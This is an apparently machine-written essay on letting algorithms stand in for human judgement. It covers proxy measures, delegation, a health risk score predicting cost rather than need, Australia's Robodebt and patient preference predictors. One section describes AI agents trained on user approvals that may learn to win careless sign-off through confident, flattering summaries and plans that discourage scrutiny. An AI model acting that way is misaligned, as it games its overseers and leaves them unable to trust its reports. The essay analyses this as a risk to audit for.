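# Relying on autonomous systems as stand-ins for human judgement

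## What it means for a system to stand in for human judgement

A system stands in for human judgement when people let its output settle a question that a person would otherwise have settled by weighing the facts. Computer systems now do this, wholly or in part, in welfare administration, health, law, finance and private life. Sometimes an institution has assigned the decision to the system, but it can also happen without that, when the person nominally in charge stops checking the output.

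Suppose a benefits agency uses an algorithm to look for fraud. The algorithm compares each claim with earlier ones, gives it a risk score and, above a certain score, recommends suspending payment pending an investigation. A benefits officer with sixty more files to clear that day reads the summary of one such case, notices nothing odd and clicks "approve", and a letter goes out in her name. She formally made the decision, but whether she made it in any fuller sense depends on things that nobody reading the letter could know: how long she had, what consequences she would have faced for rejecting the recommendation, and whether she would have caught a mistake.

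### People, machines and rules

*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) examines almost the same case, a government algorithm that searches for welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed several conflicting measures of algorithmic fairness, so an agency needs to know who is most exposed to an unfair decision before it can choose one. Even with a well-chosen measure, the result also depends on whether officials are free to depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about finding fraud or avoiding unjust accusations, and whether a citizen can bring new evidence or appeal to someone independent.

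We therefore need to examine the sociotechnical system, meaning the people, machines, rules and organisations that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. Kudina and van de Poel, following earlier philosophers of technology, divide this system into technologies, human agents and institutions, where "institutions" means rules. These rules can be formal, such as a statutory right of appeal, or habitual, such as an unspoken expectation that officers empty the queue by five o'clock. The human-machine nexus consists of the points at which people and the system depend on each other's information, decisions and actions. The benefits office has at least two such points. The officer depends on the algorithm's score, and if the agency retrains the algorithm on past cases, its later scores depend on the officer's decisions.

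The concept of a socio-technical system comes from coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations was studying British industry during postwar reconstruction. Coal was the chief source of power, but productivity in the newly nationalised mines had not kept pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and men were leaving for the factories. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls how Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. On a new seam, the Haighmoor, he was surprised to find small groups of men who swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with very little supervision. They had few accidents and absences, and their output was high. Elsewhere in the pit, the mechanised "longwall" method gave each man a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work by coercion.

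Trist and Bamforth published an article on the longwall method of mining in 1951. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a guide to that article, describes its subject as a change of technique that broke up an existing social structure. The theoretical conclusion, as Trist later put it, was that people and equipment are the two substantive factors in any work organisation, and that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well they fit. The Haighmoor evidence does not fully prove this, because better roof control had made a different way of mining possible on that seam, so the self-governing groups had different physical conditions as well as a different organisation. The account also comes from a founder of the approach. The evidence does show that the machinery had not dictated how the Haighmoor men worked, since they could have kept the usual organisation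 with minor changes and chose not to. Similarly, two agencies can buy the same scoring software, and one can teach its officers to treat the score as one fact among several while the other treats it as an instruction.

### What "autonomous" means

"Autonomous" has a technical meaning for machines that differs from its meaning for people. *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes how engineers use the word. An automatic system reacts to a threshold, as when software flags every claim above a fixed sum. An automated system follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance. An autonomous system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations that nobody specified. The fraud algorithm is autonomous in this sense if it learned its scoring from past cases.

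An older definition, from Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), calls a machine autonomous if it runs for long periods on an internal model of some part of the world, without input from sensors or a human driver. This definition includes a clock, which runs on a model of the planetary system, but excludes a car that steers by its cameras, which most people today would give as their first example of an autonomous machine. Like the newer definitions, it requires that nobody direct the machine from moment to moment.

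Autonomy in a person suggests free will, reasoning and informed choice. An autonomous officer can explain why she suspended a claim, and a colleague can persuade her that she was wrong. The algorithm is independent only in that it runs without her. This is no reason to treat its score as a considered view, and it can reduce her own autonomy, because a person who chooses among options that a system has preselected expresses her own intentions less fully. HIIG notes that engineers divide autonomy into self-sufficiency and self-directedness, and that no person or machine has either completely. On this view, autonomy is a relation between a system and the people around it. Someone considering handing a decision to a system can then ask how long it runs before anyone looks, who set its aim, and who can stop it. Engineers grade the answers as levels of automation. An AI agent, which pursues a goal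 over many steps and acts through tools, usually has more of this independence than a program that only returns a score.

### Three things people call a proxy

Dylan Mulvin, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, describes proxies as the people, places and things "that we choose to stand in for the world" (*Q&A with Dylan Mulvin on Proxies*, LSE, 2021). His examples range from proxy voters to crash-test dummies. It helps to distinguish between these kinds of proxy when making decisions about automation.

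A proxy voter casts a ballot on behalf of someone who cannot attend, and she does it well if she votes as that person wished. A software agent that books, buys or negotiates for its owner has the same kind of job, and its owner can judge it by the same standard.

A crash-test dummy stands in for a person without acting on anyone's behalf. Engineers measure what happens to it because they cannot crash people. Similarly, statisticians price a basket of goods because they cannot record every household's purchases. These are proxy measures, which people can record and use in place of something they cannot. Mulvin points out that the basket misses quality of life, and that people whose bodies differ from the dummy's template, including most women, die at higher rates. The dummy worked as designed, but the fault lay in the choice of whose body it should represent. In the benefits office, the risk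 score is a proxy measure for whether a claimant lied, which no database records.

The officer may also be a proxy, a human standing in for the machine. In that case, she supplies the signature and the legal standing, but the system has in effect made the decision. She still has the right to decide (formal authority) but has lost effective control over what is decided (real authority).

In a single fraud case, an algorithm can act for the agency, its score can be used in place of finding out whether fraud occurred, and an officer can sign off on both. These substitutions should be distinguished because they need different fixes. Giving the officer more time will not correct a score that measures the wrong thing, and if the officer only signs off on decisions, improving the score will not change that.

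Mulvin also discusses upkeep in the LSE interview. A piece of platinum-iridium long defined the kilogram. The metal absorbed traces of its surroundings, so its keepers followed written instructions for rubbing it with chamois leather. Any stand-in needs somebody to keep comparing it with what it stands for. Mulvin accepts that nobody can do without proxies, but he wants people to ask what they have let stand in for the world, and when they should reject it and demand something better.

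### Trust, reliance, delegation and dependence

Trust is an attitude toward a system, while reliance means acting on its output. The officer may distrust the algorithm but approve its recommendations anyway, because refusing one requires a written justification and approving one takes only a click. A colleague who trusts the algorithm may still check every file. The agency would therefore learn little about what its staff do from a survey of their trust in the algorithm.

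Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites decades of research that found both. Some people show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated recommendations and overlook contrary evidence. Others stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In one series of experiments, people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

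Delegation goes further than reliance. It means giving a system a decision, or adopting its output in a consequential decision with little independent checking. If the officer telephones the claimant's employer and reads the bank records before agreeing with the algorithm's recommendation, she has relied on it, but if she just clicks to approve it, she has delegated the decision, even though no policy told her to. An agency may delegate openly by regulation, or through habit without anyone deciding to.

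The agency becomes dependent on the system when it can no longer stop using it without unacceptable consequences, because the staff who knew how to assess claims by hand have left or lost the skill, or because no alternative remains. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for a different situation, in which a person must act on an output she cannot verify. Kudina and van de Poel mention it in connection with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency's system wrongly classified many citizens as high-risk. A new officer can be epistemically dependent from her first day, while the loss of alternatives usually takes longer.

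### When asking for advice becomes delegation

Individuals also move from consulting AI to delegating to it in their private lives, outside institutions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define AI delegation as adopting an AI-generated recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little verification, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation than the user would otherwise have given it. Someone who asks a chatbot for background on a symptom isn't necessarily delegating, but may be if she decides to stay at home because of its answer.

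Meeting any one of the definition's conditions is enough, so a person who carefully verifies one suggestion but never considers another has still delegated. The definition also includes framing, so a chatbot can take over part of a decision by setting out the options, without recommending anything. Delegation in this sense is not necessarily a mistake, since a person with good evidence that a system is reliable may be right to check it lightly. A suggested way to observe delegation is to check whether users adopt a recommendation that conflicts with their prior view or with expert advice, and whether they search less, seek fewer second opinions or become less willing to justify the decision in their own words.

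Social scientists have spent several years asking whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can substitute for human participants in surveys and experiments. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think it now matters more that people are substituting the models for their own deliberation. Someone who ten years ago would have asked a lawyer about a contract, consulted an adviser about a pension or thought through a moral dilemma alone now asks a chatbot. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect consequences for whole populations, including feedback loops between models and behaviour.

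Nobody knows how often this happens, as the paper acknowledges. Most of the studies it cites measured intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and few observed people making consequential decisions. The spread of words typical of language models into academic writing and podcasts shows that the models influence how people express themselves, but not whether anyone has handed over a decision. The paper is best read as a careful definition and a plausible hypothesis.

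### Early warnings and ordinary reasons

Concern about delegating judgement to machines is old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that people can always correct a machine they have built. He granted that they might in principle come to understand any machine they made, but it might finish its task before anyone understood what it was doing, and criticism might then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". By then, programs that learned to play checkers could already outplay their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice.

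Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory ruins him without acting quickly, because he finds out too late what it is doing and because its target, output, stood in for the profit he wanted. Wiener advised people who cannot intervene in time to be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really desire. This advice is hard to follow, since people often discover what they wanted only when they see the wrong thing happening. A more practical reading is to protect the time before an action takes effect. For example, if a system computes a thousand risk scores overnight, the time to protect is the period before any payments are stopped, when the scores have not yet harmed anyone.

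In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' remarks into questions. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts that his secretary, who had watched him build it, still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes at length a passage in which Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct. He argued that people should still withhold such tasks because the computer would reach its answer on a basis that no human being should be willing to accept, and he concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom."

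Better accuracy does not answer this objection, and this is the main dispute between Weizenbaum and his critics. People who judge decisions by their results will find the argument weak and possibly cruel, because if the algorithm wrongly suspends fewer people than officers do, insisting on human grounds means more claimants wrongly lose their income. A low error rate does not satisfy those who think a claimant is owed a reason another person can stand behind. Weizenbaum's wording is ambiguous, since "now" leaves room for wiser machines but the rest of the passage hardly does. He offers no test for which tasks demand wisdom, but his distinction between deciding and choosing, which SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises, gives some help. Deciding is computation, while choosing draws on judgement, including emotion. Matching a declared income against tax records is computation.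 Working out whether a muddled form is a lie or the work of a frightened person is much closer to choosing. Weizenbaum also complained in his 1972 article that technologists ask how to make a system safe when a simpler person would ask whether anyone needs it. An agency can ask whether anyone needs fraud scoring before it argues about thresholds.

Weizenbaum had himself helped to automate a task, reading account numbers off cheques, that required speed but not wisdom. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes his work at General Electric from 1955 on ERMA, a machine for processing the Bank of America's cheques. Americans were writing eight billion cheques a year by 1952, twice as many as in 1943, and bankers expected fourteen billion by 1960, but the bank still processed its own by hand.

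Consistency is another ordinary reason to delegate. An officer may treat two identical claims differently on a Monday and a Friday, while software with fixed settings will treat them alike. But if a rule is mistaken, the software will get every case it applies to wrong, whereas the errors of sixty officers would at least have varied. Access to expertise may matter even more. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can reach people who cannot find or afford a professional, improve decisions that were poor to begin with, and show people alternatives they would have missed. They present these benefits as possibilities, with no firmer evidence than they have for the harms. The expected gains may also not happen, as in the British mines, where productivity did not keep pace with the machinery.

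The comparison should also include human error, because the alternative to the algorithm is an officer with sixty files left, not an ideal judge with unlimited time. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno ask what baseline delegation should be compared with and whom it helps. In the benefits office, the second question is easy to overlook. A system may catch more fraud and pay most honest claimants sooner than the officers did, but also accuse more innocent people. A single accuracy figure would not show this increase, so the agency has to count false accusations separately.

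## Checking what the system measures in place of the judgement

An accuracy figure also depends on what the agency counts as a correct answer. If the agency trained its fraud algorithm on past cases, a score counts as correct when it matches what an officer recorded when closing the case. Some officers will have recorded confused people as fraudsters, and careful liars whom nobody investigated will appear as honest. An algorithm could match these records perfectly and still be a poor guide to who lied.

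Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call what the decision-maker cares about the "construct", and the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict the "target". The target is a proxy measure for the construct. Anyone thinking of handing over a decision can compare the two in four steps, before looking at any accuracy figures:

1. State the judgement in words, as a question that a person used to answer.
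2. Name the quantity the system predicts or maximises, including who records it and over what period.
3. List the kinds of case in which the right answer to the question and the value of the quantity would part.
4. Find real cases of those kinds, establish the right answer from better evidence, and compare it with the system's output.

The order of the steps matters because people who start from the data tend to describe the judgement in terms of whatever the database contains. The third step needs people who know the cases, such as front-line officers and claimants. For the fourth step, testing the system on held-back records from the same database is inadequate because those records contain the same target. The steps also apply when the judgement is about what one particular person would want. Coston and Kawakami (2022) make a related proposal in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the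 Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They take validity theory, which social scientists use to assess whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and turn it into questions about whether a predictive task is legitimate in the first place. A team answers these questions and records its answers.

The first three columns below come from the systems that Wang and colleagues examined. The last column adds the kind of case the third step should reveal.

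| System | Judgement | What the system predicts | A case in which they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (bail) | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | A harmless defendant who misses the hearing because he is in hospital |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Whether a child is at risk of maltreatment | Foster placement or several referrals within two years | A family that a hostile neighbour keeps reporting |
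| Navigate (universities) | Whether a student will drop out | At some universities, enrolment until the next autumn | A student who transfers to a better course elsewhere |
| Upstart (loans) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | A low-paid borrower who always repays |
| ImpactPro (health) | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | A very sick patient who rarely gets to see a doctor |

### Cost in place of need

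The health example is the best documented, because researchers obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later health records. American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, tools like these score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of the most widely used. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the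 55th.

The sample, from 2013 to 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

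The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and those patients' lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicts cost will therefore underestimate Black patients' need, however accurate it is.

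Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions. The top group under the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent under the total-cost model, but for 14.8 per cent of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5 per cent. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, cut that number to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

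The 46.5 per cent figure comes from a simulation that used each patient's actual health. The model that had to predict health reached 26.7 per cent, which is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it will miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. The programme is also based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, and changing the target did not test that.

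Later researchers have asked how someone could have caught the fault earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is reliable, well measured and a good guide to how much care people use. The warning is fair for checks that never go back to the first step, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem in a fairly ordinary way, by comparing the score with a second measure of health separately for each group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. A hospital could run such a test before buying a system, though the tool can only choose among targets that somebody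 has thought to list. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of risk factors, which matters because a factor can help predict the proxy but mislead about the judgement. For example, a long journey to the nearest clinic may predict low costs without making anyone healthier.

### Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar substitution using simple division. Under its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, it demanded repayment of welfare benefits from many people who owed nothing. This account follows the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

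The judgement was whether a person had received more than the law allowed. Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn nothing. The Department of Human Services had the pay figures that employers reported to the tax office, often a single total for the year. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system treated the difference as an overpayment.

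Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no earnings. If her employer gives the whole year as the period of employment, the system divides her A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight. She now appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. Under a made-up rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid A$400 each fortnight, or A$5,200 in all. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty would raise the bill to A$5,720. The average also understates her earnings by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so those errors do not reduce her debt.

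Cases like hers were common. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, analysed the government's data, and ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports that almost nobody who worked had completely stable earnings and many people were on benefits for only part of a year. Governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, the kind of work that averaging misrepresents.

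The department had compared tax data with people's reports for years without causing this harm. Each year it picked the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department treated the discrepancy as sufficient evidence of a debt unless the person disproved it. The expected savings depended on removing the officers. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so people would have to respond online.

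This shifted the work of finding out what had happened onto the people least able to do it. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Some people never saw the letter because the department had sent it to an old address. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without being warned that the system would average it.

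In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. It planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. In September 2016 it expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had processed. The press reported families receiving debt notices at Christmas and a young man's suicide.

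Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the proposal was being drafted, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class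 action settlement*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Any of the four steps would have revealed the problem. Writing down the judgement would have required the word "fortnight", and anyone who had done casual work could have supplied the cases for the third step. For the fourth, the department already had thousands of files in which officers had obtained details from employers, and it could have averaged those incomes and counted the false debts that resulted. Outsiders could have done some of this too if they had known the rule, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind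 automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. But secrecy and dishonesty played a large part in what happened, and checking the proxy measure does little good if the people who know the result keep it from those who decide.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy measure can also fail when its errors are not biased against anyone. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This is partly a statistical effect, which occurs even if nobody changes their behaviour.

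Let J be the true answer to the judgement, such as how much a patient needs help, and let P be the score. Suppose that P = J + e, where e is an error, and that J and e are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then the average true value among cases with a score of p is

E[J | P = p] = p · var(J) / (var(J) + var(e)).

For normal variables, the best estimate of J from P is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of J and P divided by the variance of P. Since the error is independent of J, the covariance is var(J) and the variance of P is var(J) + var(e). If var(J) and var(e) are equal, the slope is one half, and cases that score 4 have an average J of 2. A very high score usually requires both real need and an error in the patient's favour, so choosing high scores selects for both.

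Stricter selection widens the gap between the score and the true value, because the gap is proportional to the score. With equal variances the gap is half the score, so it is 1 for a case scoring 2 and 3 for a case scoring 6. Choosing the highest scorers is still worthwhile in this model, since they have the greatest need on average. But the system's buyer will be disappointed, especially at strict cut-offs like the 97th percentile. A good average fit across all patients is little evidence of how well the score works at those cut-offs.

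The problem is worse if large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Suppose J and e each have a variance of 1, but in one case in a thousand a typing mistake adds 100 to the score. If an agency picks the top 1 per cent of cases, their average true value is about 1.7, because nine in ten of them scored high without a typing mistake. If it picks only the top 0.1 per cent, almost every case is a typing mistake and the average true value is about zero, no better than choosing at random. An agency should therefore inspect the highest-scoring cases by hand before it tightens a threshold.

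The formula also shows why the health algorithm had a different kind of fault. If the error for one group averages −b instead of zero, and the groups are otherwise alike, members of that group who score p have an average true value of (p + b) · var(J) / (var(J) + var(e)). If var(J) = var(e) and b = 1, they are on average half a unit needier than other people with the same score. Collecting more patients' records would not remove this difference, because b is built into the target.

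People may also change their behaviour in response to the measure, which is how the law is more often understood. Wang and colleagues give the example of a proposal to allocate kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have a better chance of a transplant, which weakens the incentive to look after one's kidneys. Few people are likely to risk kidney failure for a better place in the queue. The effect is likely to be much larger where gaming is easy, as when a job applicant learns which words a screening program scores highly.

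### User approval as the target

AI agents often ask their users to approve a plan or an action before they continue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why records of these approvals can be poor evidence that the agent did well. The system records whether somebody clicked "approve", while the judgement is whether the action was correct and would survive careful scrutiny. Users may approve a wrong action when they are tired of approving things, when a bad plan is fluently written, or when the mistake is in a file that the agent's summary doesn't mention.

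Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. If hasty approvals count as successes, training will favour whatever tired people approve, whether or not developers intend it. Examples include confident summaries, plans that are easy to skim and fewer interruptions, all of which make the next review less careful. The result of that review may also go back into training.

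In the formula, J is the quality of the work and e is everything else that wins approval. An alert reviewer keeps the variance of e small. If fatigue lets that variance grow to three times the variance of J, outputs with an approval score of 4 have an average quality of only 1, compared with 2 when the variances were equal. The approval rate may stay the same or even rise as this happens.

Evidence supports the separate parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred flattering models and trusted them more, and took fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. In these cases, the reviewers had adopted proxy measures of their own. The paper presents the complete loop as a possibility, so it is better to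 treat it as a risk to test for than as an established fact about current agents.

Mitchell and colleagues accept training on users' preferences only if developers audit approvals against some independent measure. They argue that relying on users to give low ratings to outputs that discourage scrutiny assumes the point in dispute, that people's preferences track the quality of their oversight. A company could, for instance, draw a random sample of approved actions and have someone who did not approve them check each one without time pressure. This would estimate the share of approved actions that are wrong, which the approval rate does not measure.

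### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues doubt that better targets would be enough. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications that arguably fit the description, and examined eight of the most consequential, including the five in the table above. They identify seven recurring flaws that undermine developers' usual promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and conclude that people should regard any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

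The mismatch between what a system predicts and what it is meant to judge is one of the seven problems, and gaming is another. Several of the others would remain even if the system predicted exactly the right thing. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the decision can change the outcome. For example, a judge who sets a high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. The people being judged may also differ from those in the training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

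Some outcomes are also hard to predict. Epic, a large health technology company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, an independent study measured an AUC of 0.63. The remaining two flaws are unequal performance across demographic groups and the cost of letting people contest decisions. Wang and colleagues think adjusting the algorithm cannot fix the first, and the second reduces the promised savings.

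Human judgement relies on proxies too. An interviewer judges how well someone will do a job by how well they talk about it, and a benefits officer may read a nervous manner as a sign of guilt. Returning the decision to people does not remove the proxies, and it makes them harder to examine because nobody has written them down. The health algorithm's target was at least explicit enough for researchers to find the fault and for the manufacturer to correct most of it. Wang and colleagues write that the difficulty of predicting people's lives exists "with or without machine learning", so it counts against human forecasters as much as against models.

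In the health study, doctors could add patients to the programme at their discretion, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have produced 26.9 per cent. A better prediction target would therefore have raised the share of Black patients much more than the doctors' discretion did. However, the hospital sent doctors only the patients whom the algorithm had already flagged, so the result shows how well people correct a biased score but is weak evidence of how they would have chosen without one.

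Robodebt shows an advantage of human judgement. Officers who worked on such cases before 2015 started from the same discrepancy in the tax data, but they could phone the person and ask about it. A person with enough time can notice that a proxy measure doesn't fit a case and look for something better, which a fixed rule cannot do. An office has this advantage only if its staff have the time and authority to phone people.

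The critique is therefore more convincing about who should bear the burden of proof than as a judgement of every system. Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases because they were consequential, so the number of flaws they found does not show how common such flaws are elsewhere. A system with several of them may still do better than the office it replaces. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers and the institutions that buy from them because they have the data. A patient who was turned away could not have found or confirmed the fault in the health algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues needed unusually full access to find it, and the manufacturer could then confirm it on its own national records.

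## Systems that choose on behalf of a particular person

Some systems have to say or do what a particular person would have chosen. The right answer depends on that person's own preferences, so a system that is right about people in general can still be wrong about the individual. Whether the system predicts the person's choice and whether it may make that choice for them are separate questions, and both matter in deciding whether to use it. Accurate prediction does not by itself give a system the right to choose, just as a husband who can always predict his wife's vote has no right to cast it.

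### Patients who cannot decide

When a patient can no longer make decisions, a relative or someone the patient appointed may decide for her. In many countries this surrogate must use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if she were still able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a question of fact about what she would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the main alternative, the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being.

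Surrogates are often wrong about which treatments a patient would want. Because unconscious patients cannot say what they want, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide, record which treatments they would choose, and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions. Surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the legal next of kin, and several studies found that physicians were less accurate than either.

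The review also found, surprisingly, that discussing treatment in advance did not help, but this may not hold everywhere. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were 29 per cent more accurate on average. Across the studies that paper covers, agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71.

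Shalowitz and his co-authors wondered whether a computer could predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. They wrote a crude rule, based on opinion polls, that everyone wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that everyone refuses it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures exceed 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their background, values, experiences and hypothetical treatment choices, and use the correlations to estimate what a patient with similar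 characteristics would want.

### The base-rate trap

The rule was as accurate as families, although the only information it used about the patient was her medical condition. It could do this because people agree about many of these cases. In a survey that Shalowitz and his co-authors cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A system that always answered "refuse" to this question would be correct for 75 per cent of these adults without using any information about them as individuals.

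Suppose 750 of 1,000 patients would refuse a life-saving treatment and 250 would accept it. A system that always predicts refusal is right about 750 patients. A second system that recognises 70 per cent of the refusers (525) and 90 per cent of the accepters (225) is also right about 750, so the two have the same accuracy. But if we average the success rates for refusers and accepters, the first system gets 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin, and the second gets 80 per cent. Relying on the second system would mean treating 225 people against their wishes, while relying on the first would leave 250 people to die who wanted treatment. Choosing between them requires a view about which mistake is worse.

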